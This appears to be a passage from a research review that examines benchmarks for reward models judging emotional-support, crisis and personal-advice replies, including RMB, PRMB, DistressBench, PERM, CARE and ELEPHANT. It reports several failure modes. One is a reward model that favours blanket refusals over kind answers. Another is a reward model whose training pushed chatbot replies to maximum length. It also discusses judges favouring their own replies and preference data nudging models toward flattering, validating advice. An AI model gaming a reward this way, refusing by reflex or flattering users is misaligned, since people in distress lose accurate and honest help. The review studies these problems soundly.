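| Factuality | 475 | Avoids factual errors | 84.6 | 67.4 | 78.5 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 | 57.5 | 37.2 |
| Maths | 183 | Reaches the right answer | 77.6 | 85.2 | 70.0 |
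| Safety | 450 | Declines a harmful request, fully or partly | 96.7 | 90.9 | 95.8 |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question asked | 98.4 | 84.1 | 95.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Any right answer outscores every wrong one | 81.2 | 80.9 | 83.2 |
| Average | 1,865 | | 84.1 | 77.7 | 76.7 |

Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, than on the first RewardBench, partly because the new format lowers the score from guessing from 50% to 25%. The Stanford database lists 188 models tested on RewardBench 2 and does not mark it as saturated. Even strong models' scores vary widely between domains. For example, QRM-Gemma-2-27B gets 95.8% on safety and 37.2% on precise instructions.

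None of the six domains covers emotional support, crises, personal advice or contested beliefs. Some of these omissions are deliberate. Malik and colleagues took their safety categories from an existing taxonomy of requests that a chatbot should decline, but dropped "subjective matters" and "humanizing requests" because people still disagree about how a chatbot should handle them. A high safety score is also weak evidence of how well a reward model judges replies to someone in crisis, because each safety item compares one reply that declines with three that comply. A reward model that gave high scores to every refusal could do very well on these items and still score a curt refusal above a kind answer when someone is in distress.

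Recent work often tests an even narrower range. *RM-OPD* (October 2026) draws 35,184 samples from eight public test suites, all concerning maths, code or safety. Specialised benchmarks fill some of the gaps, including PRMB for replies to people in distress, and WritingPreferenceBench and RMGAP for style and differing preferences.

### RMB's results by scenario

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) covers 49 scenarios, 37 for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness. The researchers sorted real user messages, mostly from the WildChat collection, into these scenarios and collected replies from 14 language models. GPT-4 Turbo listed up to five features that a good reply to each message should have, then rated every reply from 1 to 5 by how many it had. The researchers paired replies with different ratings, but left out pairs with a gap of 2.5 points or more because they would have been too easy.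 This produced 10,067 pairs for helpfulness and 7,064 for harmlessness.

Emotional support appears as "Supportive Conversation", one of three scenarios within Chat, a task with 161 prompts. "Personal Opinion and Advice" is one of six scenarios within Open QA, which has 357 prompts. Under harmlessness, "Suicide & Self-Harm" has 57 prompts and 360 pairs, and "Specialized Advice" covers money, medicine and law. No scenario covers contested beliefs.

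These names can mislead. In the paper's example of a supportive conversation, the user writes, "It's very hard to use. Can you please tell me why?", which sounds like a complaint about a product. The chosen reply lists ten reasons why products are hard to use, and the rejected one asks what the user is having trouble with. One example can't show how typical this is, but a reward model that learned the same preference would do badly with someone who needed to talk.

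The researchers were also selective about the self-harm prompts, keeping only messages to which Mistral 7B, a small open model, had given a reply that a safety filter marked as harmful. The pairs mainly test whether a reward model gives lower scores to replies that encourage self-harm. They also test care to some extent, because when two replies are equally harmless, the one offering more guidance gets the higher rating.

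The paper lists accuracy in tables for the 12 helpfulness tasks and the 12 harmlessness scenarios, but shows accuracy for the finer helpfulness scenarios only in a chart. The next table gives pairwise accuracy for some of the 19 models.

| Model | All helpfulness | Chat | Open QA | Specialised advice | Suicide and self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (LLM judge) | 81.5% | 80.1% | 80.6% | 89.5% | 83.7% |
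| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (LLM judge) | 83.8% | 82.3% | 84.2% | 91.9% | 76.5% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 77.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% | 88.1% | 80.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1% | 71.1% | 77.5% | 88.9% | 77.5% |
| Eurus-RM-7b | 81.8% | 81.2% | 82.2% | 89.3% | 65.1% |
| InternLM2-20b-reward | 76.3% | 74.9% | 68.4% | 87.4% | 60.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 65.3% | 62.3% | 65.6% | 74.4% | 71.7% |

Eurus-RM-7b is the best scalar reward model on helpfulness and does well on chat, but it scores 24 points lower on self-harm than on specialised advice. Sampling error is too small to explain the gap, since the standard error on a self-harm score is between about two and six points, even with 360 pairs drawn from only 57 prompts.

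The pattern holds across all 19 models. A rank correlation of 1 means the models rank in the same order in both categories, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. Calculated from the paper's pairwise figures, the correlation is about 0.92 between chat and text classification but only about 0.39 between chat and self-harm. Zhou and colleagues report a correlation of 0.45 between self-harm and specialised advice. So a reward model's rank in ordinary chat is a good guide to its rank in some other everyday tasks, but a poor guide to how it handles a message about suicide.

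Zhou and colleagues argue that reward models have difficulty doing well on both helpfulness and harmlessness, based on a rank correlation of −0.57 between the two among ten top models. But selecting models that do well overall tends to create a negative correlation by itself, because a model that is weak on one makes the list only if it is strong on the other. Across all 19 models, the overall pairwise scores for helpfulness and harmlessness have a correlation of about +0.7.

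Some of the published figures look wrong, so the table is better for comparing models than for reading exact scores. GPT-4o scores above 83% in eleven of the twelve harmlessness scenarios, but its overall harmlessness score is 81.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best-of-N accuracy on classification is 70.0%, which isn't possible with 31 test lists, because 21 correct would give 67.7% and 22 would give 71.0%.

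Newer models score only slightly higher overall on RMB. *Reason Only When Needed* (April 2026) reported a top score of 74.3% for a generative reward model with 32 billion parameters, compared with 73.8% for GPT-4o in the original tests.

### Why a high average says little about a missing category

The most direct evidence comes from reward models that Malik and colleagues trained from one base model, varying the preference data. One dataset was the Tulu mix, with 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o, and the other was the Skywork mix, with 80,000 pairs chosen from existing datasets.

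| Preference data | Average | Factuality | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu mix | 63.5 | 74.3 | 71.3 |
| Skywork mix | 66.7 | 62.9 | 93.7 |
| Both | 68.2 | 73.3 | 88.9 |

The first two averages are about three points apart, but the Skywork-trained model is 22 points better on Focus and 11 points worse on Factuality. In maths, the base model mattered more. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen reward model trained on both mixes scored 71.6%, while a Llama model ten times its size scored 69.9%.

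It isn't clear whether emotional support scores depend more on the base model, as maths scores do, or on the preference data. The poor counselling scores of the two Skywork reward models suggest that preference data can matter a lot.

Averaging over several benchmarks doesn't solve the problem. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares reward models on five benchmarks, and three of the older models have averages within 0.3 points of one another. Of these three, Starling-RM-34B is the worst on RewardBench 2 (45.5%) and the best on RMB (72.0%), and the reverse is true of Eurus-RM-7b (58.1% on RewardBench 2 and 65.5% on RMB).

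Malik and colleagues report that benchmarks agree closely, but their correlations are raised by three models they deliberately made bad by training on reversed labels, which any sensible test puts at the bottom. Across 17 of their reward models, including those three, RewardBench 2 has a correlation of 0.97 with the first RewardBench and 0.89 with a test built from Chatbot Arena votes, which are the closest of these to everyday conversation. Without the three bad models, the paper's scores give a correlation of only about 0.46 between RewardBench 2 and the Arena votes.

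### Searching for disagreement

A fixed benchmark can only test what its builders thought to include. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) instead search a large pool of prompts for the replies on which two reward models disagree most. The pool needs no labels, because a judge looks only at the disputed cases.

They drew 1,000 prompts and had five language models answer each one. Ten reward models then scored every reply. Since each reward model has its own scale, the researchers rescaled its scores to run from 0 to 1. For reward models A and B and two replies to the same prompt, they calculated

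D = |[s_A(reply 1) − s_A(reply 2)] − [s_B(reply 1) − s_B(reply 2)]|

where s is the rescaled score. One of their prompts asks what happens if a lemming jumps off a cliff. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B gave the shorter answer 0.907 and the longer one 0.319, while ArmoRM, another reward model, gave them 0.596 and 0.745. The margins are +0.588 and −0.149, so D is 0.737.

For each of the 45 pairings of reward models, Luo and colleagues kept the ten cases with the largest D. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better reply in each of the 450 cases, and a reward model won a case if it scored that reply higher and the other model didn't. The researchers then used the Bradley–Terry formula, which is also used to train reward models, to turn the wins into a ranking.

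The ten models rank very differently here than on RewardBench 2. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the leader on RewardBench 2, came last and agreed with Claude, the judge, on 24.9% of its disputed cases. The older Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came first with 91.6%. These percentages aren't ordinary accuracy, because when two models prefer opposite replies, one of them must disagree with Claude. The average over the ten models is therefore close to 50% by construction.

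The ranking was fairly stable across five runs with different prompts and language models. In a sample of 200 cases, Claude agreed with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 95.0% and with the majority of three human researchers on 94.5%.

But a reward model can win this competition without generalising well everywhere. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B gets only 65.3% of RMB's helpfulness pairs right and 69.2% of the counselling pairs. The prompt pool may partly explain this. Although Luo and colleagues call it open-domain, they built it by rewriting questions from six language-model benchmarks that mostly test knowledge, maths, code and common sense. The same search could be run on messages from people in distress, although it would be harder to find a trustworthy judge.

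Luo and colleagues describe three failures in reward models: favoring short answers where the question needs detail, failing to recognize good writing or reasoning, and applying one standard to every task. All three would matter in emotional support, but the evidence is five selected cases. In one, two reward models differ on a poem for Women's Day. The newer Skywork model favors neat rhymes, and Claude favors a looser, bolder poem. The Skywork model's choice counts as a failure only if Claude's is treated as correct. Favoring short answers is a fault when scoring answers about physics, but it might help when scoring replies to someone who is upset.

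### From benchmark score to trained assistant

A benchmark score is useful to a developer if it predicts how good a chatbot the reward model will produce. Malik and colleagues tested this in two ways and got very different results.

In the first experiment, a chatbot called Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 answers to each question in seven standard tests, and each of 113 reward models picked the answer it scored highest. A reward model's RewardBench 2 score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of its picks. Zhou and colleagues also found that models ranked higher on RMB generally made better picks, while rankings on the first RewardBench were only weakly related to the quality of picks.

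Reinforcement learning was much less predictable. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu chatbot, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. The table shows four of the 17.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Picking from 16 drafts | Chatbot after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-based, familiar prompts | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu-based, familiar prompts | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
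| Tulu-based, unfamiliar prompts | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Based on Llama Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

Among Tulu-based reward models that had trained on the kinds of prompt used in the chatbot's training, the nine that scored above about 50 on RewardBench 2 worked about equally well, producing chatbots that scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Reward model scores below about 50 did predict worse chatbots, and the worst reward model, which scored 6.1, produced a chatbot that scored 38.0.

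The reward model based on Llama Instruct has the highest benchmark score of the 17 and is the best at picking replies, but training with it improved the chatbot by only 0.4 points. Llama Instruct and Tulu both start from the same Llama 3.1 base model, so a difference in later training was enough to cause this poor result. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models give slightly higher scores to replies from their own base model's family, though they don't show that this explains the small improvement. They advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to a model from their own chatbot's family, instead of using the high-scoring model itself.

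The result for unfamiliar prompts is the most relevant to left-out categories. Two Tulu-based reward models were trained only on the Skywork mix, then used to train chatbots on prompts from the Tulu mix. Those chatbots scored 57.0 and 58.5, about one to three points below the others, even though the reward models had respectable benchmark scores. The two mixes also differ in their replies and labels, so unfamiliar prompts may not explain the whole loss. The nine tests don't measure how a chatbot responds to someone in distress, and the loss there could be larger or smaller.

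### What a low score could mean

Eurus-RM-7b gets 65.1% on suicide and self-harm. Its training data may have lacked such conversations, which seems plausible because Zhou and colleagues describe it as a reward model trained for hard reasoning tasks. The pairs may also be difficult to judge, though GPT-4o does much better, at 83.7%.

Or the labels may be wrong, as with the counselling pairs. In a sample of RMB's harmlessness pairs, human annotators agreed with GPT-4 Turbo's labels 78.0% of the time. If that rate also holds for self-harm, GPT-4o's higher score comes partly from sharing GPT-4 Turbo's preferences.

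To separate these explanations, we would need to know how many training pairs each category had, and developers seldom publish that. They often name the datasets they used, but the names don't show how many prompts came from people in crisis. Even the total amount of data is unclear for some models, which is partly why Wang and colleagues mark several large or closed models as not directly comparable. Without counts by category, a developer can see that a reward model is weak on self-harm but can't tell whether training it on more pairs about self-harm would help.

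## How well do reward models judge replies to people in distress?

Bad support is usually less obvious than the harmful replies in RMB's self-harm pairs. A counsellor can be polite, safe and fluent while missing the point, or can leave a client slightly more discouraged each week. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models detect faults like these. (This is a different group from the Zhou and colleagues who built RMB.) The best reward model does about as well on pairs as one of the practitioners who checked the labels, while another built from the same language model does much worse. The test's design makes both scores hard to interpret.

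### How PRMB works

PRMB uses 118 cases of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment that helps people examine and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Each case has six sessions, which progress from gathering information and setting goals to preventing relapse and consolidating progress. The cases come from the American Psychological Association's website, CBT textbooks and DiaCBT, a synthetic dataset of therapy conversations.

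Judging a reply in the fifth session requires information from the first four, but full transcripts would be very long. Each prompt therefore contains a summary of the earlier sessions, a summary of the current session so far, and the last few turns. Of the 13,893 prompts, 6,948 have a pair of replies and 6,945 have a list of five.

The good reply is always the counsellor's reply from the source case. To get the bad replies, Zhou and colleagues prompted ten language models to reply as the counsellor but with a subtle fault. They took the faults from a 2024 review of research on clients' bad experiences of therapy, which sorts the complaints into 21 kinds. For example, some clients felt judged or unheard, and others lost hope or found that their problems grew. Each kind of complaint appears about equally often in PRMB. The researchers discarded bad replies that were obviously poor or were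 much longer or shorter than real counsellors' replies.

Three licensed CBT practitioners then judged 200 of the pairs. Individually, they preferred the counsellor's reply in 86%, 92% and 94% of pairs. All three agreed on 84% of pairs, and the majority preferred the counsellor's reply in 96%. These figures imply that all three chose the counsellor's reply in 160 pairs, two of the three did in 32, and all three chose the supposedly faulty reply in the other 8. So about 4% of the labels look wrong, and a reward model that scores in the high 80s does about as well as an individual practitioner.

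The table shows nine of the 16 models. Guessing gives 50% on pairs and 20% on lists of five.

| Model | Role | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-N accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Reward model | 86.5% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | LLM judge | 78.0% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | LLM judge | 83.7% | 62.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Reward model | 83.7% | 60.9% |
| InternLM2-20b-reward | Reward model | 81.2% | 57.6% |
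| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | LLM judge | 78.6% | 55.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | Reward model | 76.0% | 48.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 73.1% | 45.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | LLM judge | 65.1% | 40.0% |

Best-of-N accuracy is on average 23 points below pairwise accuracy. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that pairwise accuracy overstates how well the models would do in practice. That may be true, but we should expect a large drop because random guessing would also score 30 points lower on best-of-N.

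### Two reward models from one base

The best model and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranks 14th of 16, are both general reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, according to *SteerRM* (2026) for the first and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) for the second. The base model and its size therefore can't explain the gap between them of 13 points on pairs and 21 on lists.

Skywork's developers also trained on far more data, 26 million pairs. The Tulu and older Skywork mixes that Malik and colleagues used for their reward models, including the PRMB winner, contain about 350,000 pairs in total. At least for this base model, more general preference data didn't produce a better judge of counselling.

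Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B was trained on the same 26 million pairs as the Llama version and gets 83.7% of PRMB's pairs right, so Skywork's pairs don't seem to teach something wrong about counselling. Even the Qwen version with 0.6 billion parameters beats the Llama version with 8 billion on PRMB. The Llama version does better on general tests. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports two sets of results in which it averages more than six points above the 8B Qwen version.

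So the poor result seems to come from this particular combination of base model and data, or from a mistake in running the model on PRMB, such as formatting the prompts incorrectly. A mistake seems less likely because the same model also came last of ten in the competition that Luo and colleagues ran. Zhou and colleagues don't give a score for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a prompted judge, which would show whether the winner's reward training added skill or Skywork's reduced it.

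### Which faults get through

Zhou and colleagues looked more closely at the three best reward models and the three best LLM judges. On pairs, these six models averaged 85.8% when the fault was in the therapist's behaviour, such as judging the client or not listening, and 79.4% when it was a harmful effect of treatment, such as loss of hope or growing problems. On lists, they also report that judging, belittling and not listening were easier to catch. The hardest faults were growing problems, loss of motivation or hope, and unpleasant feelings during therapy, on which even the best models often scored below 65%.

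This pattern is plausible because some replies are hard to judge without knowing what came before. Suppose a client says that she shouted at her son again. The reply "You knew that would upset him" is judgmental, and a reader can tell from that sentence alone. "These patterns tend to stay with people, so let's aim to manage it" might badly discourage her or might be fair, depending on how the past five sessions have gone.

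However, the figures for lists are too inconsistent to add much support. The paper puts the average for each of the four groups of faults between 65% and 68%, but the six models' overall average on lists is only 63%. According to the text, accuracy falls most between pairs and lists for faults in the therapist's behaviour, which would put that group at about 65%, the bottom of the range. But according to the chart's caption, harmful effects have the largest fall. The difference of about six points on pairs is therefore the main evidence that models miss slow harms more often.

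Some categories also don't suit single replies. "Increased problems after therapy" describes how a client is doing weeks or months later, which one reply can't show. A bad reply in this category is a language model's guess at what an unhelpful therapist might say during therapy.

The results by session are mixed. Zhou and colleagues' best model improved from an average of 75.8% in early sessions to 81.2% in late ones, although they argue that judging gets harder as therapy progresses. GPT-4o mini ranked the good reply first in 62.3% of lists from the first session and between 58.9% and 68.5% in the last three. The summaries may partly explain these results, because the models didn't have to search five old transcripts for the relevant facts. A reward model that had to read the full history might do worse.

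Accuracy varies more clearly by technique. The six models average above 76% on summarising, behavioural techniques, building motivation and setting homework, but only about 65% on setting the agenda, reviewing the week and defining the goals of therapy. These figures average accuracy on pairs and lists, so guessing would score 35%. The researchers suggest that the harder techniques are more subjective or depend more on context. For example, an agenda that suits one client may be wrong for another. The result for goals is the least certain because it rests on only 165 prompts.

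### Reasoning, examples and reference material

Zhou and colleagues also tried four common ways of improving an LLM judge without training it. The table gives best-of-N accuracy.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Two worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Revising its own verdict | Retrieved CBT material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 62.7% | 60.0% | 57.8% | 62.9% | 65.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 55.8% | 53.8% | 50.5% | 54.8% | 60.3% |
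| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 40.0% | 38.7% | 25.4% | 20.7% | 48.1% |

Step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy on lists for all three judges. On pairs, it changed the accuracy of the two larger judges by less than a point. The smallest judge fell to 50.3% on pairs with reasoning and to 48.0% when it revised its own verdict. Those scores are close to guessing, so the model probably failed to follow the task or the answer format, rather than reasoning to a worse judgment. All three judges are small and fairly old, so the result may not hold for newer models trained to reason.

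Worked examples lowered accuracy by one to three points on both pairs and lists. Retrieved material raised every judge's accuracy, by 1.8 to 4.4 points on pairs and 3.2 to 8.1 on lists. The researchers attribute the gain to knowledge of CBT that the judges lacked, but they don't specify which documents they used. Some of PRMB's cases come from CBT textbooks. If the retrieved material came from the same books, it might have helped the judges recognise the books' writing style as well as good therapy.

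### Could a model pass by recognising the author?

In every PRMB comparison, the good reply comes from the source case and the bad ones from prompted language models. A reward model could therefore score well by favouring the counsellors' writing style, without detecting any of the planted faults. The practitioners' check doesn't rule this out, because the practitioners judged the same kind of pair and may also have preferred the counsellors' style.

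A model can learn to tell text written by people from text written by models, but general models may not be able to do so without training. For the companion chatbot Echo-N1, Zhang and colleagues trained a judge to decide whether a person or a machine had written a message, and it was right 90.8% of the time. General models prompted to do the same did no better than guessing, with Gemini 2.5 Pro scoring 42.1%, GPT-5 43.7% and a Claude Sonnet model 50.7%.

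PRMB's reward models were not trained on its pairs, so authorship would help them only if their general preferences happened to favour the counsellors' prose, and it could just as easily hurt them. A reward model that favours polished chatbot replies would lose points whenever the counsellor asked something plain, such as "What went through your mind then?" Some of the 13-point gap between the two Llama-based reward models may reflect how strongly each one favours chatbot prose rather than how well it detects a discouraging remark.

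The good replies also don't all come from real counsellors, because DiaCBT is synthetic. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many of the 118 cases it supplied. In those cases both replies are artificial, and a reward model could only gain by distinguishing DiaCBT's style from that of the ten other models.

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's accuracy falls by only 4.5 points from pairs to lists, while every other model's falls by at least 19. The researchers describe the LLM judges as choosing directly among the candidates. A judge that sees all five replies at once can notice that one is unlike the other four, which it can't do with a pair. Authorship may also have affected the results, because DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, GPT-4o mini and another of the judges, gpt-oss-20b, wrote some of the bad replies and so were sometimes judging their own work.

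A better test would have the same language model write both replies, one with the fault and one without. The researchers already produced each faulty reply by altering a prompt for a good one, so this would take little extra work.

The researchers checked whether PRMB scores predict how well reward models choose among drafts. Four chatbots wrote 16 replies to each counselling prompt, each reward model picked one, and the researchers used BERTScore, an automatic measure of text similarity, to compare the picks with the counsellor's reply. The rank correlation with these results was 0.70 for PRMB and 0.63 for RewardBench 2. The reported significance levels imply that only nine reward models were tested, so the difference between the two benchmarks is negligible. BERTScore also favours any reward model that gives high scores to prose like the counsellors', so it can't show whether the models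 detected the faults.

### When the person is in crisis

PRMB covers planned therapy and excludes replies with unsafe content. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) covers suicide and self-harm. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of its 718 conversations. Each conversation has a checklist of about ten weighted criteria, such as pointing the person to a particular crisis service. A language model drafted most of the checklists, but the clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria and added many of their own. When 25 chatbots replied to these conversations, the median chatbot met 71.4% of the criteria by weight and the best met 88.4%. Reference replies that clinicians wrote or revised met 98.7%.

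Rein and colleagues then asked whether a model that had left something out would recognise a reply that included it as better. They looked for criteria that a model's reply had failed and the clinician's reference reply had met. They showed the model both replies in random order, without saying who wrote them or showing the checklist, and asked which was the better message to send. They then showed it the same replies with the criterion and asked which one met it.

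| What the model did | Share of missed criteria, by weight |
|---|---|
| Preferred the reference reply and named what its own had left out | 7.1% |
| Preferred the reference reply without naming the omission | 3.9% |
| Didn't prefer the reference reply, but saw that it met the criterion | 85.0% |
| Couldn't tell which reply met the criterion | 4.1% |

So the models could nearly always apply the clinicians' criteria when they saw them, but they seldom preferred the reply that met them.

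A model may favour or disfavour its own replies regardless of their content. To measure this, the researchers used baseline pairs, in which neither reply met the criterion. On these pairs, three models never preferred the alternative to their own reply and one always did. The researchers therefore report how much more often each model preferred the alternative in ordinary pairs than in baseline pairs. For example, a model that prefers the alternative in 30% of ordinary pairs and 20% of baseline pairs has a margin of 10 percentage points. The shares in the table are not adjusted for the baseline, so a general preference for the model's own replies may have raised the 85%.

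The comparison with a clinician's reply probably raised the disagreement too. Models preferred the alternative 34.0% of the time when it was another model's reply that met the criterion, and 10.4% of the time when it was the clinician's reply. Some of the disagreement is therefore about the clinicians' manner and not the missing content. Length explains less, since models still preferred their own reply in 92.8% of the 607 conversations where the two replies were within 20% of each other in length.

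The models produced justifications for their omissions in 39.4% of cases involving practical resources such as crisis lines, but in only 5.3% of cases involving compassion. These justifications may occasionally be right, because a reply can miss one item on a checklist and still be the better message. Rein and colleagues found only a weak link between checklist scores and whether clinicians would send a reply, and the clinicians barely agreed with one another about which replies to send. The 85% therefore measures how often the models' overall judgement departs from the checklist, and some of those departures may not be mistakes.

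These results all come from language models prompted as judges. DistressBench didn't test any trained reward models, so it gives no estimate of their accuracy in a crisis. Its results are still relevant because such language models often label the training pairs for reward models, as GPT-4o did for PsyCoPref. If the labelling model prefers a warm reply with no crisis line, the reward model will learn to prefer it too. Training the reward model on clinicians' choices instead might correct this. The judges' strong preference for their own replies may not carry over to a scalar reward model, which writes no replies.

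### Reward models built for empathy

Several groups have built rewards specifically for emotional support, and one has compared its reward directly with a general reward model. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PERM*, don't train a reward model at all. They prompt GPT-4o mini with written criteria to give three scores between 0 and 1: how well the chatbot understands the person, how well its reply expresses that understanding, and how supported the person would feel. PERM combines them as a harmonic mean:

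empathy reward = 3 / (1/understanding + 1/expression + 1/reception)

With scores of 1, 1 and 0.25, the reward is 0.5, while an ordinary average would be 0.75. A warm reply that misunderstands the person therefore can't earn a high reward. PERM also subtracts a penalty for flattery, repetition and other poor writing.

Wang and colleagues trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen chatbot with PERM and another with a general reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. They tested both on EQ-Bench3, where an LLM judge scores emotional intelligence out of 100.

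| Training | EQ-Bench3 score |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original chatbot | 60.1 |
| General reward model | 62.3 |
| PERM | 66.6 |
| PERM without the understanding score | 62.3 |

The general reward model improved the chatbot a little, and PERM improved it about three times as much. For PERM's understanding score, GPT-4o mini rates an analysis of the person's situation and feelings that the chatbot writes before its reply, not the reply itself. Without this score, PERM did no better than the general reward model, so its advantage may come from training the chatbot to think about the person first rather than from judging replies more accurately.

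Sixty-eight people also compared the chatbots' replies. On EQ-Bench3 scenarios, they preferred PERM's chatbot to the general reward model's chatbot 66.7% of the time for empathy and 72.2% for overall emotional intelligence. On test conversations from the dataset used in training, they preferred it 50.0% and 61.1% of the time. Each figure has a margin of error of about ten points, so PERM's lead is clear only on EQ-Bench3.

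PERM uses the same criteria throughout a conversation. CARE, the system described in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, uses an 8-billion-parameter model to write new criteria and weights for every turn, and a second model to score the replies against them. The developers trained the first model partly on 2,800 pairs of replies judged by people. On 166 pairs held out from training, the reply that people preferred scored higher in 59.4% of cases, tied in 11.5% and scored lower in 29.1%. Before this training, it scored higher in 49.3%. Counting ties as half, accuracy rose from about 56% to a still modest 65%.

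The chatbot trained with CARE improved far more than one would expect from those figures. On SentientBench, where a simulated user's feelings change over the conversation, it scored 91.4 out of 100, compared with 9.1 for the original chatbot and 9.6 for a version trained with PERM. In a three-way comparison with two rival systems, fifteen annotators with psychology-related backgrounds chose CARE's replies 51.5% of the time.

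The developers also replaced CARE's criteria with a scalar reward model, and the score dropped to 22.9. This drop is weaker evidence about general reward models than it appears, because the scalar model came from MICA, another empathy-training system. MICA as a whole scored 79.0 on the same test, which suggests that its reward model doesn't work well in a different training method.

Zhang and colleagues compared a scalar reward model with generative ones more directly, training both kinds on the same empathy pairs. One test set contained familiar kinds of reply, and the other contained replies written by a different language model, Kimi-K2. The generative models and Gemini had to pick the right reply in both orders of presentation, so they would score about 25% by guessing, compared with 50% for the scalar model.

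| Model | Familiar replies | Replies from Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model (WorldPM-72B), trained on empathy pairs | 98.0% | 78.3% |
| Generative reward model (Qwen3-32B), trained on empathy pairs | 93.3% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-32B as an LLM judge | 77.7% | 56.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as an LLM judge | 88.8% | 92.0% |

The 32B Qwen model was less accurate on unfamiliar replies than on familiar ones, by 21 points without empathy training and 24 points with it, so most of the gap comes from the unfamiliar set being harder for this model. Training raised its accuracy by 15.7 points on familiar replies and 12.4 on unfamiliar ones, so most of the benefit carried over. An 8B model gained only 6.6 and 2.9 points. Gemini, which had no training on these pairs, did best on the unfamiliar replies, although it needed a prompt thousands of tokens long. The comparison did not include a general reward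 model.

Despite its 98% accuracy, the scalar model worked poorly as a reward for training. When the researchers trained a chatbot with it, the replies soon grew to the maximum length. The scalar model had apparently learned to reward length itself, because the preferred replies in the empathy pairs were usually longer. Training with the generative model was stable, though the researchers also used a second reward for sounding human, which may have helped.

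The labels in most of these studies come from language models, clinicians or annotators, not from the people who needed support. *From Measurement to Expertise* (Shayegani, Suh et al., 2025) uses ratings that people gave after their own conversations with a chatbot. Some of the 672 conversations were about distressing events, and others were about work or writing. The researchers froze a general reward model and trained a small network on its internal representation of each conversation to predict how much empathy the user had felt. The predictions correlated with the users' ratings at 0.43, so the reward model's representation contains some information about how supported people feel. The paper doesn't report whether the reward model's original scores are related to those ratings.

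## Do reward models favour agreement when people ask for personal advice?

A reward model may learn to favour flattery even if its training data contains no personal advice. When a user states a correct fact, the reply that agrees is usually the better one, and a reward model trained on many such comparisons might learn to favour agreement in general. It could then apply that preference when a user asks whether she was wrong to insult her daughter.

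Preference data slightly favour agreeable replies, and not only when people ask for advice. The evidence that reward models learn this preference is indirect, because it comes from preference data, chatbots and people's ratings rather than from the scores of trained reward models.

### Which replies win in advice data

In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for flattery in preference data about personal advice. They used GPT-4o to pick out 1,404 questions about users' own lives from three public datasets: 946 from PRISM, 359 from LMSys and 99 from UltraFeedback. PRISM and UltraFeedback score several replies to each question, so the researchers compared the highest-scoring reply with the lowest-scoring one.

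GPT-4o then marked each reply for three habits: validation (phrases such as "your feelings are valid"), indirectness (offering suggestions instead of telling the user what to do), and accepting the framing (working within the user's assumptions without questioning them). In a check on 150 replies for each habit, GPT-4o matched the majority of three human annotators 83% to 88% of the time.

The researchers also took 5,000 pairs from each half of Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Most of these pairs have nothing to do with advice. The table gives the share of preferred and rejected replies that show each habit.

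| Data | Validation | Indirectness | Accepting the framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice questions | 38% vs 33% | 58% vs 54% | 18% vs 19% |
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness | 4% vs 4% | 45% vs 51% | 79% vs 60% |
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 6% vs 4% | 49% vs 31% | 31% vs 49% |

On advice questions, preferred replies were only five points more validating and four points more indirect than rejected ones. The gap in indirectness is only about twice its standard error. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) also measured indirect action in *Social Sycophancy*, an earlier version of the paper, and found no difference between preferred and rejected replies. A reply counts as indirect action if it only suggests ways of coping, such as breathing exercises, when the user may need to change the situation, perhaps by leaving a bad relationship.

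A five-point gap in validation between preferred and rejected replies would train a reward model to favour validation only mildly. If the two replies in a pair validate independently of each other, exactly one would validate in about 46% of pairs, and it would be the preferred reply about 55% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry formula, that corresponds to a score difference of about 0.2. The preference would be stronger if the two replies tended to match, because the same gap would then come from fewer pairs in which only one reply validates.

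Ordinary courtesy may explain some of the gap. In one example from *Social Sycophancy*, a user who hates winter asks how to get through it. The preferred reply is the only one that begins by acknowledging the user's feeling, and its tips are much like those in the other replies.

The rates of accepting the framing, 18% and 19%, are surprisingly low, given that the 11 chatbots in *ELEPHANT* accepted the framing in 88% of their replies to another set of advice questions. The paper's chart may show the measure reversed, but the two rates would still differ by one point.

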